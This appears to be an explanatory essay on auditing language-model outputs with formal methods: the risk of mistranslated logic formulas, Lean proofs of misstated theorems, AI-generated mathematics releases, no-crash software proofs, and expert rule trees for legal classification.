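The missing record of the formalisation matters less than it might seem. An auditor can compare each formula with its sentence without knowing how the model produced it, just as an auditor can check a clerk's entry against the truck. The trouble is that small differences in meaning are easy to miss. Suppose the model had taken "only" to mean that the depot checks exactly those trucks that have pistons:

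```
A1′  for every X, checked(X) if and only if pistons(X)
```

The solver still answers "no" for truck 45, so checking only the answer reveals nothing wrong. Then somebody adds that truck 43 has pistons and asks whether the depot checks its oil. Neither answer follows from the original text, because the depot may skip some trucks with pistons. With A1′, the solver proves that the answer is yes, and every step of the proof is valid.

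### How often the translation is right

Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, were early examples of this division of labour. Logic-LM sent the solver's error messages back to the language model so that it could correct its formulas. This helps when a formula doesn't run, but it wouldn't catch the mistake in A1′, which runs without error. LINC had the model translate each problem several times and took the most common answer. That helps when the mistakes vary between translations, but a model that misreads "only" once may misread it the same way every time.

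*Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes models trained to write programs for the Z3 solver, read its feedback and revise. The tests covered 37 benchmarks with 7,254 problems. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 85.6% to 97.0% per attempt. The share of problems it got right in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. If its failures had been independent across attempts, those shares would have been about 54% and 89%, so the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, and voting can do little to correct such failures.

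These figures measure answers, and a right answer can come from a wrong formula, so the 97% puts no upper limit on the rate of mistranslation. The paper acknowledges that a solver's success doesn't guarantee a faithful translation, so it also evaluates the quality of the programs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites other work from the same year on a verifier trained to detect incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged, as A1′ does for truck 45.

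*VERAFI* (2025) keeps a plain-language version beside each of its formal rules about financial reports, which makes the rules easier to check for readers who don't know the formal language. But if the same model wrote both versions, they may share a misunderstanding, so an auditor still has to compare them with the original requirement. VERAFI puts its rules into the language model's prompt as guidance and doesn't apply them to the finished answer. The model may not follow this guidance, so the existence of a formal rule is not evidence that the answer obeys it.

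### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean statement that looks like this theorem. In ordinary notation it reads:

```
for all a, b, c, n in ℕ,
if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
```

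Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is stated in Lean over all of ℕ, which includes zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An author who tried to prove this version would at least find out that something was wrong. But its negation has a very short proof, which Lean would accept, and a careless reader could then announce a machine-checked disproof of the theorem. An auditor checking the proof would find no faulty step, because the mistake is in the statement, which uses ℕ instead of the positive whole numbers.

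A more reliable checker wouldn't help with this, because every correct checker would still accept the proof about zeros. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other programs can recheck the proofs Lean exports, but that protects against bugs in the checker, such as one Buzzard mentions that affected the soundness of Lean itself.

Fermat's Last Theorem now has a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote it largely autonomously in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about it until he had seen it compile, which it did on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

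### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

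About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones had none. Lean would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps. OpenAI had warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some unformalised results "could have issues". In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

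When OpenAI withdrew the two dependent papers, it did by hand what a truth maintenance system does automatically. Other results in the release also depend on one another. For example, Leech and colleagues explain that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new results from the release. The problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. An auditor who relies on one paper therefore needs to know which others it uses, and whether a program has checked those too.

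A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main claim. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that some formalisations were unfinished. The 13% therefore shows how often someone who knew only that a paper "has Lean code" would have been wrong to assume that the code covered the main theorem, not how often theorems were mistranslated.

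For the other theorems, people have to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the two matched. A month later, Buzzard found that people had still not done the necessary tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Some formal statements take far more work to check than others. One of the most important results in the release limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little risk that it is misleading. By contrast, the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in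 an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. The argument has some force, because if one of the definitions described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete, and a false classification would have no proof. But it works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. A mistake that weakened the theorem, for instance by leaving some groups out of its scope, could make it easier to prove.

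In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's description of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean does part of the sceptic's job by checking that every step is justified. A human sceptic can also ask why a definition has the form it does, which is the question that matters for those 5,600 lines.

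### The search behind a proof

A finished proof contains no record of the search that led to it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. It published the prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI called the summaries "reasoning traces", a label Leech and colleagues reject.

If a proof has passed Lean and its statement is right, a missing search record doesn't make the theorem less certain. But without the prompts, an outsider can't tell how much of an idea came from a person. The failed attempts matter for the manuscripts without Lean code. If the model wrote many convincing but wrong proofs and OpenAI filtered them out, a reader would want to know how good the filter was, and the three withdrawn papers show that it wasn't perfect.

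A proof trace from a knowledge base can also leave out failed searches, but an engineer can log them by changing a setting or a few lines of code. A log of everything a language model wrote during its search would be readable but might not reflect the model's computation.

### Proving that software doesn't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved that the compiled versions of 123 open-source libraries have certain security properties. The work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

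The proofs build on fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A proof can cover every input up to a given size, not just those a test tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. They show that for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

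Choosing the right statement is easier here than in mathematics, because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. People can check one general definition carefully and use it for all 239 entry points. But the property is fairly weak, since a library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy it.

The proofs also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If that model differed from the real machine in an important way, the difference would affect all 239 proofs, but they would still pass the checker. More generally, Marra and colleagues say that a guarantee covers what a user wants only if the formal specification captures it.

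### Expert rules around a language model

Most everyday decisions don't have a definition as clear as "doesn't crash". German law, for example, makes it a crime to incite hatred against certain groups in a way that could disturb the public peace, and no formula determines whether a social media post does that. In a method called Rulemapping, an expert writes the logical structure of the law as a tree, and a language model answers only the questions at its leaves. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested it on this law. In simplified form, the tree is:

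```
illegal = attack AND public peace AND target
attack  = incites hatred
          OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures
target  = protected group
          OR section of the population
          OR individual, as a member of either
```

For each leaf of the tree, the model gets the post and a short note on how courts interpret that part of the law, and answers yes or no. An ordinary program combines the answers. One post in the study called for wiping out ethnic Germans. It counts as a call for violence and has a protected target, but fails the condition about public peace, because commentators on the law hold that a majority group doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. The tree therefore classifies the post as not illegal under this provision, and someone who disagrees can see which answer to dispute.

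von Cossel compared the tree with two kinds of prompt. The detailed prompt contained the same legal material and described the same logic, but nothing forced the model's verdict to follow from its answers about each element. The short prompt gave only the task and the post. The table shows results for 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were illegal according to the annotators, and recall is the share of illegal posts that the system flagged. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

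| Model | Tree | Detailed prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

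With the detailed prompt, more than half of the posts each model flagged were legal. Many models seemed to be judging whether a post was offensive. For example, most of the prompted systems flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different paragraph of the law covers. The tree raised precision for every model, which suggests that enforcing the logic helped more than describing it.

The paper's headline figures, precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and recall of 0.82 to 0.89, describe only the top three models. With the tree, GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts, though its accuracy was 92% because illegal posts were rare. The misses may be partly because one wrong "no" is enough for the tree to miss an illegal post. If a model correctly recognises each of the three required elements 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will miss about 14% of illegal posts.

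An expert labelled a smaller set of 102 posts, nine of them illegal. GPT-4o found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five others when given the tree, but found all nine and wrongly flagged 22 when given the detailed prompt. Nine posts are too few to rank the models. The six models are at least a year old, and newer ones may follow a detailed prompt better. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group as well as a Max Planck institute, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

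The annotators had labelled 15 elements of the law for each post, but the study scored only the final verdict. An auditor therefore can't tell from the results how often the tree reached the right verdict through a wrong leaf. Comparing the leaves with the existing labels would show this and take fairly little work.

The tree is easier to repair than a trained network. If a court changes the meaning of "public peace", an expert can rewrite the note at that leaf without changing the others. A legal researcher who didn't specialise in this law built the tree in about three hours and spent another four or five refining it on about 50 posts. This is little work for one offence, but covering a whole legal code would take a lot. Von Cossel acknowledges that the expert's choice of structure and notes can introduce bias.

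### The auditor's three questions

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose a similar arrangement for drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in a factory, the company has to classify the problem, investigate its cause, approve a remedy and document everything. A formal model of this process would determine which task comes next, while a language model would carry out the tasks that involve reading and judgement. Software between the two would check each output before the process moves on.

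They separate three questions that an auditor will ask about any step:

1. Why did this step happen at this point? The process model answers this with its record of states and transitions.
2. What evidence did the system consider, and how did it reach its judgement? Only the language model's reasoning and its references to evidence bear on this.
3. Did the step satisfy the formal constraints? The software layer answers this with its record of checks.

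Suppose an inspector finds a contaminated raw material, and the language model has to classify the problem as minor, major or critical. The company must notify the regulator of a critical problem. If the problem is critical but the model answers "minor", the company won't notify the regulator, and neither the process model nor the software layer will reveal the mistake. The process model will accurately show that the classification took place at the right time, and the software layer will accurately show that "minor" is a permitted answer that requires no notification. The mistake is in the model's judgement, and the only record of that judgement is the model's own explanation, which Rombach and colleagues warn may not reflect its computation.

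Stricter constraints can catch some mistakes. A program can easily enforce the rule that whoever investigates a problem must not approve the remedy, but it can't formally verify that the remedy addresses the cause, which is what the company most needs to know. *LEANGUARD* has a similar limit. It uses a procedure proved correct in Lean to decide whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on a human-reviewed policy and the agent's previous actions. The proof guarantees only that the procedure's decisions follow from the formal policy and the trusted inputs, so a false input can lead the procedure to allow the wrong action.

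Rombach and colleagues suggest sending uncertain judgements to a person and marking each part of an explanation as either guaranteed by the system's structure or a best effort by the language model. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a working system, but the markings would be useful even in a simple log. In the contaminated material case, they would show the auditor to check the word "minor" and the inspection report behind it before the long, accurate record of what followed.
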